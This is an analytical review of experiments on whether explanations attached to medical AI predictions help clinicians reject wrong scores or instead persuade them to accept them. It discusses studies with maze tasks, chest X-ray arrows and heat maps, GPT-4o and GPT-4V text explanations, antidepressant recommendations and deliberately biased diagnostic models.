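Suppose one score in 20 rests on a faulty input. If a doctor has to spend ten minutes in the record to check each score, she spends 200 minutes for every fault she finds. If the explanation always leads her to the right reading and the check takes one minute, she spends 20 minutes per fault.

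The researchers tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

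In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without the highlighted route, over-reliance was higher on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The route made no notable difference on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where finding a way through is hard but following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall is fairly easy.

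Two further studies varied how hard the explanation itself was to check. A written route ("left, up, right, up...") was harder to check because people had to match each word to the maze. Other versions made errors easier to see, either by stopping the route at the wall it had wrongly crossed or by turning it blue beyond that point. Over-reliance fell more when checking took less effort. In a fourth study, it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In a fifth, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

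The experiments are good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. They also make the disagreement with the first view less clear-cut, because the blue line worked by making the important part of the explanation prominent. A hospital could similarly highlight an oxygen reading that had dropped ten points in a minute, since a drop that fast is more likely to come from a loose probe than a failing lung.

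However, the participants were members of the public recruited online and mostly paid $4 for 20 minutes. They had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, whereas clinicians seldom get feedback that quickly.

Errors are also easier to recognize in a maze than in most medical predictions, because a route through a wall is certainly wrong and anyone can see the wall. Nothing in the list behind the 60% is impossible. An oxygen saturation of 86% is ordinary in pneumonia, so the doctor finds the error only because she also looks at the patient. If the fault lies in the model, for instance because it gives too much weight to heart failure, she has nothing at the bedside to compare that weight with.

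### Arrows on X-rays

Medical images are closer to the maze, because a small shadow on a chest X-ray can be hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points to it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of pointing in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Their participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in doing so.

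Each doctor reviewed eight cases online, each with a short history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system for some doctors and to an experienced radiologist for others. In half of each doctor's cases, arrows on the image pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

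With arrows, the internal and emergency doctors' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' rose by 3.4 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them substantially too. The internal and emergency doctors reached 86.8% accuracy when the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI, compared with 88.0% for radiologists who received advice under a colleague's name, without arrows.

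But the advice was always correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the doctor agreed with the advice, with or without slight changes. The result therefore shows that arrows made doctors more likely to agree. A doctor might have agreed because they followed the arrow and recognised the abnormality, or simply because they were impressed that the system could point to something. Gaube and colleagues had expected people who could check the advice to become more confident in their diagnoses, but the arrows changed average confidence by no more than about 0.1 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers suspect that the doctors in this experiment would have failed too.

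Like a bright heat map, the arrows may have helped partly by directing doctors' attention. They appeared automatically when the doctor opened the image, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have needed them less because they already knew from the written findings where to look. If so, an arrow that wasn't presented as an explanation might have worked as well.

### What clinicians ask for

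Doctors generally say they want explanations. Diprose and colleagues gave physicians a hypothetical case in which a machine learning calculator estimated the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The estimate came with a treatment recommendation, and the researchers used what physicians said they would do as a proxy for trust, according to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that 88% of the 170 physicians preferred an explainable system to one without explanations. Those who found the output easier to explain also tended to understand and trust it more.

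Nobody asked these physicians what they would give up for an explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability* makes this point because its participants, members of two citizens' juries, had to weigh explanations against accuracy and came to starkly different conclusions. Some specialists also have doubts. In *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology*, a 2025 interview study, participants thought explanations were necessary because doctors and algorithms can come into conflict, but two of them called explainability overrated and thought it would reduce the algorithm's performance.

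Clinicians also want explanations to be short. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care. The clinicians preferred feature attributions to counterfactuals or if-then rules, and 30 of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important features. Wanting a short list makes sense on a busy ward, and the cost-benefit account would predict it. But the model used 55 features, so a short list could leave out a faulty value, particularly if the fault made the patient look healthier.

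The study is less informative about whether explanations help clinicians check a score. All five patients were realistic high-risk cases, and the main questions were whether explanations increased trust and understanding. Clinicians reported modest increases in both. An explanation that helps clinicians catch errors should sometimes reduce their trust in a score, but there was little opportunity for that in these cases.

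Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked when clinicians would open an explanation. They interviewed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, who had tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk of treatment failing to control the virus. One participant would click for an explanation if the score were high but the patient seemed to be at moderate or low risk, and probably wouldn't if the score matched their impression of the patient. Wu and colleagues concluded that clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the score.

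Opening the explanation only when the score seems wrong saves time and directs attention to the cases the clinician doubts. But the clinician and the model can be wrong for the same reason. If the doctor has seen the reading of 86% on the chart but has not yet visited the woman with pneumonia, the doctor may agree with the model that the risk is about 60% and have no reason to open the explanation.

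Some of the HIV staff wanted to use explanations to decide what to do. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk, 20% of it attributed to drug use and 15% to homelessness, and thought social workers could then try to find the patient housing. Housing may well help people take their medicine. But the figure for homelessness reflects how that entry changes the prediction, and some of its effect may come from problems that often accompany homelessness, such as addiction. Housing the patient could therefore lower the score by more than it lowers the risk.

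Other requests had more to do with checking. One clinician saw an entry for injection drug use in 2022 and wanted to know when somebody had recorded it. The mock-up also numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, which made old results hard to tell from new ones. Adding a date beside each input would take little effort and would help staff spot outdated information, even if they didn't understand Shapley values.

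Intensive care staff didn't much mind explanations that contradicted each other, provided that the warning itself was accurate. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, they showed participants the main factors behind the same warning according to two explanation methods. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the second method's factors matched it. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would still have to work out what was wrong with the patient.

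Both warnings they saw were correct, but a doctor on the ward has to act before she knows whether a warning is right. If she uses the explanation to decide, disagreement between explanation methods becomes a serious problem. One method might list urea as the top factor in the pneumonia patient's score, while another might list oxygen. A doctor who saw only the first list and knew about the woman's kidney disease might discard a sound score because the explanation had overstated urea's contribution to it.

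## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the score is right

The same list of contributions that might prompt a doctor to check the oxygen probe could also reassure her. She reads that her pneumonia patient scores 60% because the patient is 74, has heart failure and has an oxygen saturation of 86%. That sounds like someone who might die, so the 60% seems more believable than it did on its own. The reasons fit what the doctor knows about pneumonia in general, but she hasn't checked them against the patient, who is chatting comfortably.

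People who hold this view think explanations usually persuade clinicians whether or not the score is right, because clinicians seldom test a plausible reason. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo made a similar argument in 1986, when they wrote that detailed reasoning can make even an inaccurate message more persuasive.

When the score is right, this view and the checking view predict much the same thing, because doctors will follow the score whether they have checked it or are merely impressed by it. When the score is wrong, the checking view predicts that explanations will make clinicians follow it less often, while this view predicts that they will make clinicians follow it more often. An experiment in which all the advice is correct, like the test of arrows on X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, therefore can't show which view is right.

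### An experiment with 257 medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) used advice that was sometimes wrong. They gave 15 exam-style cases to each of 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was correct. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats.

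The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o had picked the right drug in 73.4% of the 817 cases in the question bank. On their own, the students had answered an average of 61.7% of ten similar questions correctly.

The researchers paid students for accuracy. Each set of estimates earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the truth, counting the correct drug as 1 and the others as 0. A student who gave the correct drug 100% earned 2 yuan, one who gave a wrong drug 100% earned nothing, and one who gave each drug 20% earned 1.20 yuan. Under this rule, students earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

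Half the students got a paragraph of medical reasoning with the advice, and half got the advice alone. The researchers measured accuracy as the average share of points that students gave to the correct drug. Accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher with the explanation when the advice was right (93.7% versus 87.4%) and 4.9 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong (9.4% versus 14.3%).

Explanations also made students more certain. On a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (everything on one drug), their certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. A doctor who is surer of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to order another test.

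The persuasion view predicts this pattern, but the students could check little in the explanations. Each one interpreted facts from the case description, which the students had to take as true, and there was no patient to examine. A student who didn't already know which drug suited the man's blood fats had no easy way to find a flaw in the reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that reasons persuade people who can't verify them, but weaker evidence that they would persuade a doctor who can check the probe at the bedside.

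### Treating advice as more accurate than it is

Khanna and colleagues model the effect with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Let p be the probability that a student gives the recommended drug before she sees the advice. The AI is right with probability μ, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. Her new probability for the recommended drug should be:

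p·μ / [p·μ + (1 − p)·(1 − μ)/4]

Suppose a clinician thinks drug A has a 60% chance of being the right one, drug B 30% and the other drugs 10% combined, and the AI recommends B. With μ at 0.73, she should raise B to 82% and cut A to 15%. If A is the right drug, the advice has badly misled her even though her reasoning was perfect. So some of the damage from wrong advice comes from listening to a source that is usually right.

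In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight of the recommendation, p·μ, by a further factor, exp(λ·q), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly good explanations sway the reader. If the factor is 2, the student raises B to 90% and cuts A to 8%. She therefore gives the correct answer 8 points more if B is right and 7 points less if A is right. She now behaves as if the AI were right 84% of the time.

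The researchers use the same factor in both cases because they assume that a language model's explanations are equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. This may not be true of people's explanations. Khanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which people's explanations to each other helped true answers spread more than false ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. A colleague who is guessing may also hesitate. GPT-4o's paragraphs read fluently either way, but nobody in the experiment rated how convincing they were, so the assumption is untested.

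The researchers also used the model to infer what accuracy each student must have assumed, given how she changed her estimates. Students who saw explanations acted as if the AI were right 88.2% of the time in cases where it was right, and 79.2% in cases where it was wrong. Both figures are above 73%. Students who saw no explanation acted as if the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations added only about 4 of the 15 excess points when the advice was right and about 3 of the 6 when it was wrong. The instructions had also told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was not unreasonable.

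Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because students moved their estimates further when given explanations, and this increase was larger after wrong advice than after right advice. This argument is less convincing, because students who had already chosen the right drug had little room to move when the AI agreed with them. The gap in assumed accuracy between right and wrong advice was also about as large with explanations (9 points) as without them (8).

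### The break-even accuracy

Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the advice is right. If a is the AI's accuracy and the two effects stay constant, the net change in points is:

a × 6.3 − (1 − a) × 4.9

At 73.4% accuracy this is a gain of 3.3 points. The gain falls to zero at an accuracy of 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or 44%, and below that explanations do more harm than good. The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would mean a net gain of 1.9 points and a break-even accuracy of 52%, but the tables in that draft already show 6.3 and 4.9.

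The effects varied widely within the experiment. The break-even accuracies below are calculated from the gains and losses that Khanna and colleagues report for different groups.

| Students | Gain when advice is right | Loss when advice is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Shown one recommended drug | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% |
| Shown two drugs with probabilities | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% |
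| Less accurate but confident | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20% |
| More accurate but unsure | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |

Explanations most helped students who were confidently wrong. GPT-4o's 73.4% accuracy was too low to help students who knew more but doubted themselves, and explanations made them do slightly worse overall. These groups came from an exploratory analysis, and some of the estimates are very uncertain.

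The comparison of formats is relevant to risk scores because they are probabilities. Explanations seemed to do more harm when the advice was given as probabilities, such as "70% drug B, 30% drug A", although many researchers expected that format to keep readers cautious. The difference in harm was only 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities gave the correct drug more points after wrong advice (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

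The effects depended on who was right at the start, which is a better reason to expect the break-even point to move. Explanations cut accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student's first choice was right and the advice was wrong, and raised it from 74.6% to 88.4% when the first choice was wrong and the advice was right. They changed little when student and AI were both right or both wrong. The reported averages imply that students started with the right drug in about 60% of the cases that GPT-4o got right and 30% of those it got wrong.

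Experienced doctors would start out right more often. If they did so in 80% and 60% of those cases, and explanations affected them in the same way, they would gain about 3 points from explained right advice and lose about 9 from explained wrong advice. The advice would have to be right about 74% of the time for the gains to offset the losses, which is slightly above GPT-4o's accuracy.

But experienced doctors may be harder to persuade. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations swayed the public toward both right and wrong answers, but did not sway experienced primary care physicians. Novices may be worse off than Khanna's students. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that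 misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. If correct explanations really had no benefit, any model that sometimes gave misleading ones would lower accuracy overall.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

GPT-4o's explanations were all text, so they don't show whether other kinds persuade people as much. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

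Each participant saw 20 of the suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The researchers presented the four sets as the work of four different AI models, but one image classifier had made every suggestion, and it was right in 70% of cases.

Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. The two judgements could differ, since a system might wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs but accurately describe a shadow that bleeding could cause. A doctor who checks the description will find the shadow in the described location and may then accept the wrong diagnosis.

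Across all the X-rays, participants were about equally accurate with each of the four displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were less accurate than those who saw only a heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3). The text was most misleading when its content was fairly correct. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than when they saw no explanation.

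Participants tended to accept a correct suggestion even when its text explanation was poor, so their accuracy in these cases was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map. Overall, they agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The difference was small, but it appeared for both correct and incorrect suggestions, as the persuasion view predicts.

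Kayser and colleagues suggest that people over-relied on text explanations because they sound assertive and human. The system had learned to write from real radiology reports, so its sentences read like a radiologist's. It also wrote each explanation to support a finding the classifier had already chosen. Participants preferred text to the other displays and thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

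They spent an average of 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with text and 36.0 seconds on one without an explanation, so they did not just skip the text. But they spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. If they had been testing the reasons, they might have spent longer on the faulty ones.

A bad heat map is easier to recognise than a bad text explanation. If the suggestion is pneumonia and the bright patch lies over the patient's shoulder, anyone who can read an X-ray will see that something is wrong. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful, but their ratings of text showed no such pattern. Adding a heat map to the text probably helped because it gave participants something to compare the text with. When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, participants who saw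 text and a heat map together were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text and 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only a heat map.

Heat maps could mislead too. When a heat map's quality didn't match the suggestion's, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Some of the study's differences lose statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combining text and heat maps when quality matched remains significant. The findings are compatible with the checking view, since participants could use an explanation to catch an error if the explanation looked wrong. They were most at risk of being misled when a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation.

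### If the model is better than the clinician

Someone could accept all this evidence and still argue that persuasion is useful when the model is more accurate than the person reading its advice. The results from the students in Khanna's study support this argument. They averaged about 68% without explanations and 71% with them, and would have averaged about 73% if they had always put all their points on GPT-4o's recommendation. Explanations therefore improved their answers by bringing them closer to copying the AI. The same effect might be useful in a hospital whose model predicts deaths better than its junior doctors do.

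The benefit lasts only as long as the model is better than the doctor. Challen and colleagues describe an eye-scan model that became unreliable after a change of machine. If explanations work by persuasion, doctors would keep following a model like this, because its explanations would sound as good as before. Copying the model also wastes information that only the doctor has, such as that the pneumonia patient looks well.

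Khanna and colleagues therefore propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high, or only to clinicians with below-average accuracy. The second rule would require hospitals to track each clinician's performance. They estimate a net gain of 4.4 points from the confidence rule and 4.7 from the competence rule, compared with 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for requiring transparency from all high-risk systems, and want regulators to require randomised trials of explanations instead.

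Those estimates support the proposal less than they seem to. The 4.4 and 4.7 appear to be gains per explained case, but the confidence rule would show an explanation in only 52% of cases, and the competence rule would show explanations to only half of the students. The rest would gain nothing. Averaged over all cases, either rule would add 2.3 to 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from always explaining.

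The confidence rule does poorly because GPT-4o's confidence poorly predicted its accuracy. It was right in 74.4% of its high-confidence cases, barely more than the 73.4% overall. Even a perfect rule, which showed explanations only when the advice was right, would gain an average of 4.6 points, 1.3 more than always showing them. The hospital would also have to know when the model was wrong, in which case it could warn the doctor about the score directly.

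## Whether explanations help clinicians reject a wrong score

Hospitals usually find out that a score was wrong too late to withhold it, or never, so the clinician has to catch the error when the score appears. Some experiments, including the test of arrows on X-rays, can't show whether explanations help clinicians do that, because all the advice they gave was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice to keep the study short, and acknowledges that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications.

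### What an experiment has to compare

Suppose doctors see 100 wrong scores without explanations and accept 40 of them. If other doctors see the same scores with explanations and accept 25, the explanations helped them check the scores. If they accept 55, the explanations made the wrong scores more convincing. If they accept 40, the explanations either had no effect or helped some doctors and misled others equally often.

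A study that only compares doctors who saw a wrong score and its explanation with doctors who saw no score can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because any drop in accuracy could come from the score itself.

The result should also depend on whether the explanation exposes the error. In the pneumonia example, a list of contributions might show that the make of the X-ray machine had added 0.8 points to the patient's total, which any doctor would find suspicious. But the list would look normal if the error came from a slipped probe or an excessive weight for heart failure.

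### Accurate facts and the wrong drug

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios. Five had no recommendation, eight had a good one and four had a bad one. The researchers made up the recommendations and attributed each to a different model, so that clinicians couldn't learn how accurate any one model was.

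Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The bad recommendations were drugs they had rated poor, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Each bad drug was the top recommendation, and the other four drugs on the clinician's screen were reasonable.

Each recommendation came with one of four displays. One had no explanation, and another had a placebo explanation that said only that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes. A third listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The last gave prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep. Without any recommendation, clinicians scored an average of 0.357 (95% confidence interval 0.333 to 0.381).

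| Display | Score after a good recommendation | Score after a bad recommendation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Four facts | 0.397 | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

Bad recommendations clearly lowered the average score, from 0.357 to 0.299. Good ones raised it to 0.384, which could be chance. The best-known result is that clinicians did significantly worse with a bad recommendation explained with four facts (0.262) than with no recommendation, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation. When the same bad recommendations came without an explanation, the score was 0.298, a difference of 0.036, and the intervals overlap widely. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant differences among the four displays.

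Because a bad drug scored 0, the averages give a rough idea of how many clinicians switched to it. A score of 0.298 would result if about one clinician in six had switched from an average choice to the bad drug. The score with the four facts corresponds to just over one in four. That difference is large enough to matter if it is real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

Clinicians could not have spotted the error from the four facts alone. The facts came from the patient's actual history, so they matched the case description. To reject venlafaxine, a clinician had to know that it is a poor choice for someone with high blood pressure. Prescribing rules can supply that kind of knowledge, and clinicians who saw the rules had the highest score after bad recommendations, though not reliably so.

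### Reasons written after the fact

A language model can cause the same problem with more fluent text. Xu and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 2024, one with the public and one with doctors, which they reported in a December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

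In the public experiment, 623 people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image model's predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

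The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the image model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons behind the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the image model had reached its answer, so it could not reveal a fault in that model's reasoning. It could only find features that fitted the answer. In one case the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, and anyone who checked would have seen that this was true.

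The table shows how far accuracy moved, in percentage points, from participants' own unaided answers.

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text produced the largest gain after right predictions and the largest loss after wrong ones, as the persuasion view predicts. After adjustment for differences between participants, text readers lost 6.2 points more after wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval from 13.7 points more to 1.3 points less). The evidence is better when right and wrong predictions are combined. The gap between results after right and wrong predictions was 11.3 points wider with text than with the prediction alone (interval 1.0 to 21.6), so people who read the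 text followed the model more closely.

Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the prediction was wrong but the explanation was good, people who read a text explanation lost about 12 points more than people who saw a heat map (interval 1 to 23). Kayser and colleagues found a similar result with chest X-rays, where fairly accurate text was the most harmful when it accompanied a wrong suggestion.

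Text still helped the public more than any other display overall, because the model was usually right. The gain was 7.7 points with text, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone.

### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

If explanations fail because they leave errors hidden, they should work better when the error is visible. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by building models with a known fault.

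The study surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was responsible.

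Two of the cases had no AI prediction, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and another predicted heart failure whenever the patient was obese. The explanations were heat maps, and with the biased models they highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

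Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8).

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models. The interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have had no effect or done slight harm. At the top of the interval, clinicians would still have lost about 4 points.

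This result is stronger evidence against the checking view than the antidepressant experiment, because here the explanation contained the evidence that the prediction was unsound. It doesn't confirm the persuasion view either, since clinicians followed the biased models no more often with heat maps than without them. It is closest to the prominence view's prediction that explanations make little difference, although Jabbour and colleagues did not vary prominence.

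To reject a prediction because of a heat map, a clinician has to look at the map, understand that the model relied on the bright area, and decide that the area is irrelevant. The last step is difficult on a chest X-ray because the ribs and spine overlap the lungs in the image. If the model relied on thin bones, the bright area can look as if it marks the lung behind them. It is unclear from the accuracy figures which step the clinicians failed at.

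The table compares the three experiments by what a careful reader could have found in the explanation. The last column gives the effect, on a 100-point scale, of adding the explanation to a wrong output.

| Explanation | What a careful reader could find | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts about a patient with depression | Accurate facts, with nothing about the drug's risks | −3.6 |
| Text about a mole, read by the public | Real but ambiguous features | −6.2 |
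| Heat map on a chest X-ray | Highlighting on an irrelevant part of the body | +2.3 |

Explanations that did not show the error had negative effects, and the one that showed it had a positive effect, as one would expect if visibility matters. But each of the three effects could be due to chance, and the experiments also differed in their participants and tasks. At most, the results suggest that an explanation that shows the error is safer than one that hides it.

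### Doctors, students and the public

The doctors in Xu and colleagues' second experiment seem to be an exception. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. They used the same four displays, and the AI was right in about 79% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points with any display, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

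According to Columbia DBMI, Xu's interpretation is that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced people it becomes part of the evidence. A doctor who reads that a rash is "ring-shaped" can think of several diseases that cause rings, but someone who has heard only of Lyme disease may take the word as confirmation.

This is plausible, but the experiment was a poor test of it because the doctors had so little accuracy to lose. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. At that rate, each doctor would have been right on about 0.3 of the roughly 2.5 cases where they saw a wrong prediction. Members of the public were right 69.7% of the time on the easier melanoma task, so each would have been right on about 1.4 of their two cases with wrong predictions.

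Wrong predictions reduced the public's accuracy by between a fifth and a third. The same proportional loss would have lowered the doctors' accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. A drop that small would have been hard to detect, since the intervals for comparisons between displays extend about 12 points in each direction.

Accuracy also misses some cases in which a doctor follows the AI. If a doctor mistakes a rash for psoriasis and then switches to Lyme disease because the AI wrongly suggests it, her score stays the same because both answers are wrong, even though the AI has changed her diagnosis and possibly the treatment. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure resistance better.

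The comparison with 320 medical students is more useful because they did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among the doctors than among the students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (interval 2.2 to 12.4).

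Students therefore seem to rely on the AI somewhat more than doctors do. Part of this gap may just reflect knowledge, because people who know more dermatology will more often get the right answer when the AI is wrong, however they treat its advice. Students probably fall between doctors and the public, as Khanna's results would also suggest, but the public did a different task, so they can't be compared directly with the other two groups.

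Experience didn't protect everyone. The clinicians who chose antidepressants had typically been prescribing them for ten years, and bad recommendations still made them less accurate. Jabbour's participants all worked in hospitals, and their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they were shown the biased models' predictions. Even Dratsch's most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. All of these groups started out more accurate than the primary care physicians, so their accuracy had further to fall.

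One result suggests that the doctors were evaluating the text. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the text, the correlation rose to 0.49. The improvement remained when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made confidence a worse guide to accuracy in those cases. A doctor who is unsure about a wrong diagnosis can still order a test or refer the patient. But each doctor saw only one display, so the finding depends on a small group.

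Adding text to the prediction did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the prediction and text, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the study for MIT, Zewe reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone.

The timing of the AI's suggestion may also have mattered. Half the participants saw it before giving their own answer. Among physicians who read text, seeing the suggestion first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. But with 153 doctors spread over eight groups, that is only about four people, and final accuracy was similar in both orders. If the effect is real, it matters for hospitals because a risk score is often on the screen before the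 doctor has met the patient.

### Better explanations, training and real patients

Defenders of explanations can object that these experiments used poor ones. Jabbour partly agrees, telling Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanations. Heat maps in particular have a weak record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the improvement from adding heat maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

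A better explanation format may help clinicians reject a wrong score. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of language-model explanation on physicians diagnosing radiology cases. Physicians did 7.2% better when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer (P = 0.040). They did 9.7% better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list of alternative diagnoses (P = 0.004), so the list was no better than no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

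That is the best recent evidence for the checking view, and it shows that results for one format may not apply to another. But overall accuracy can also rise because physicians accept more of the model's right answers, as Khanna's students did.

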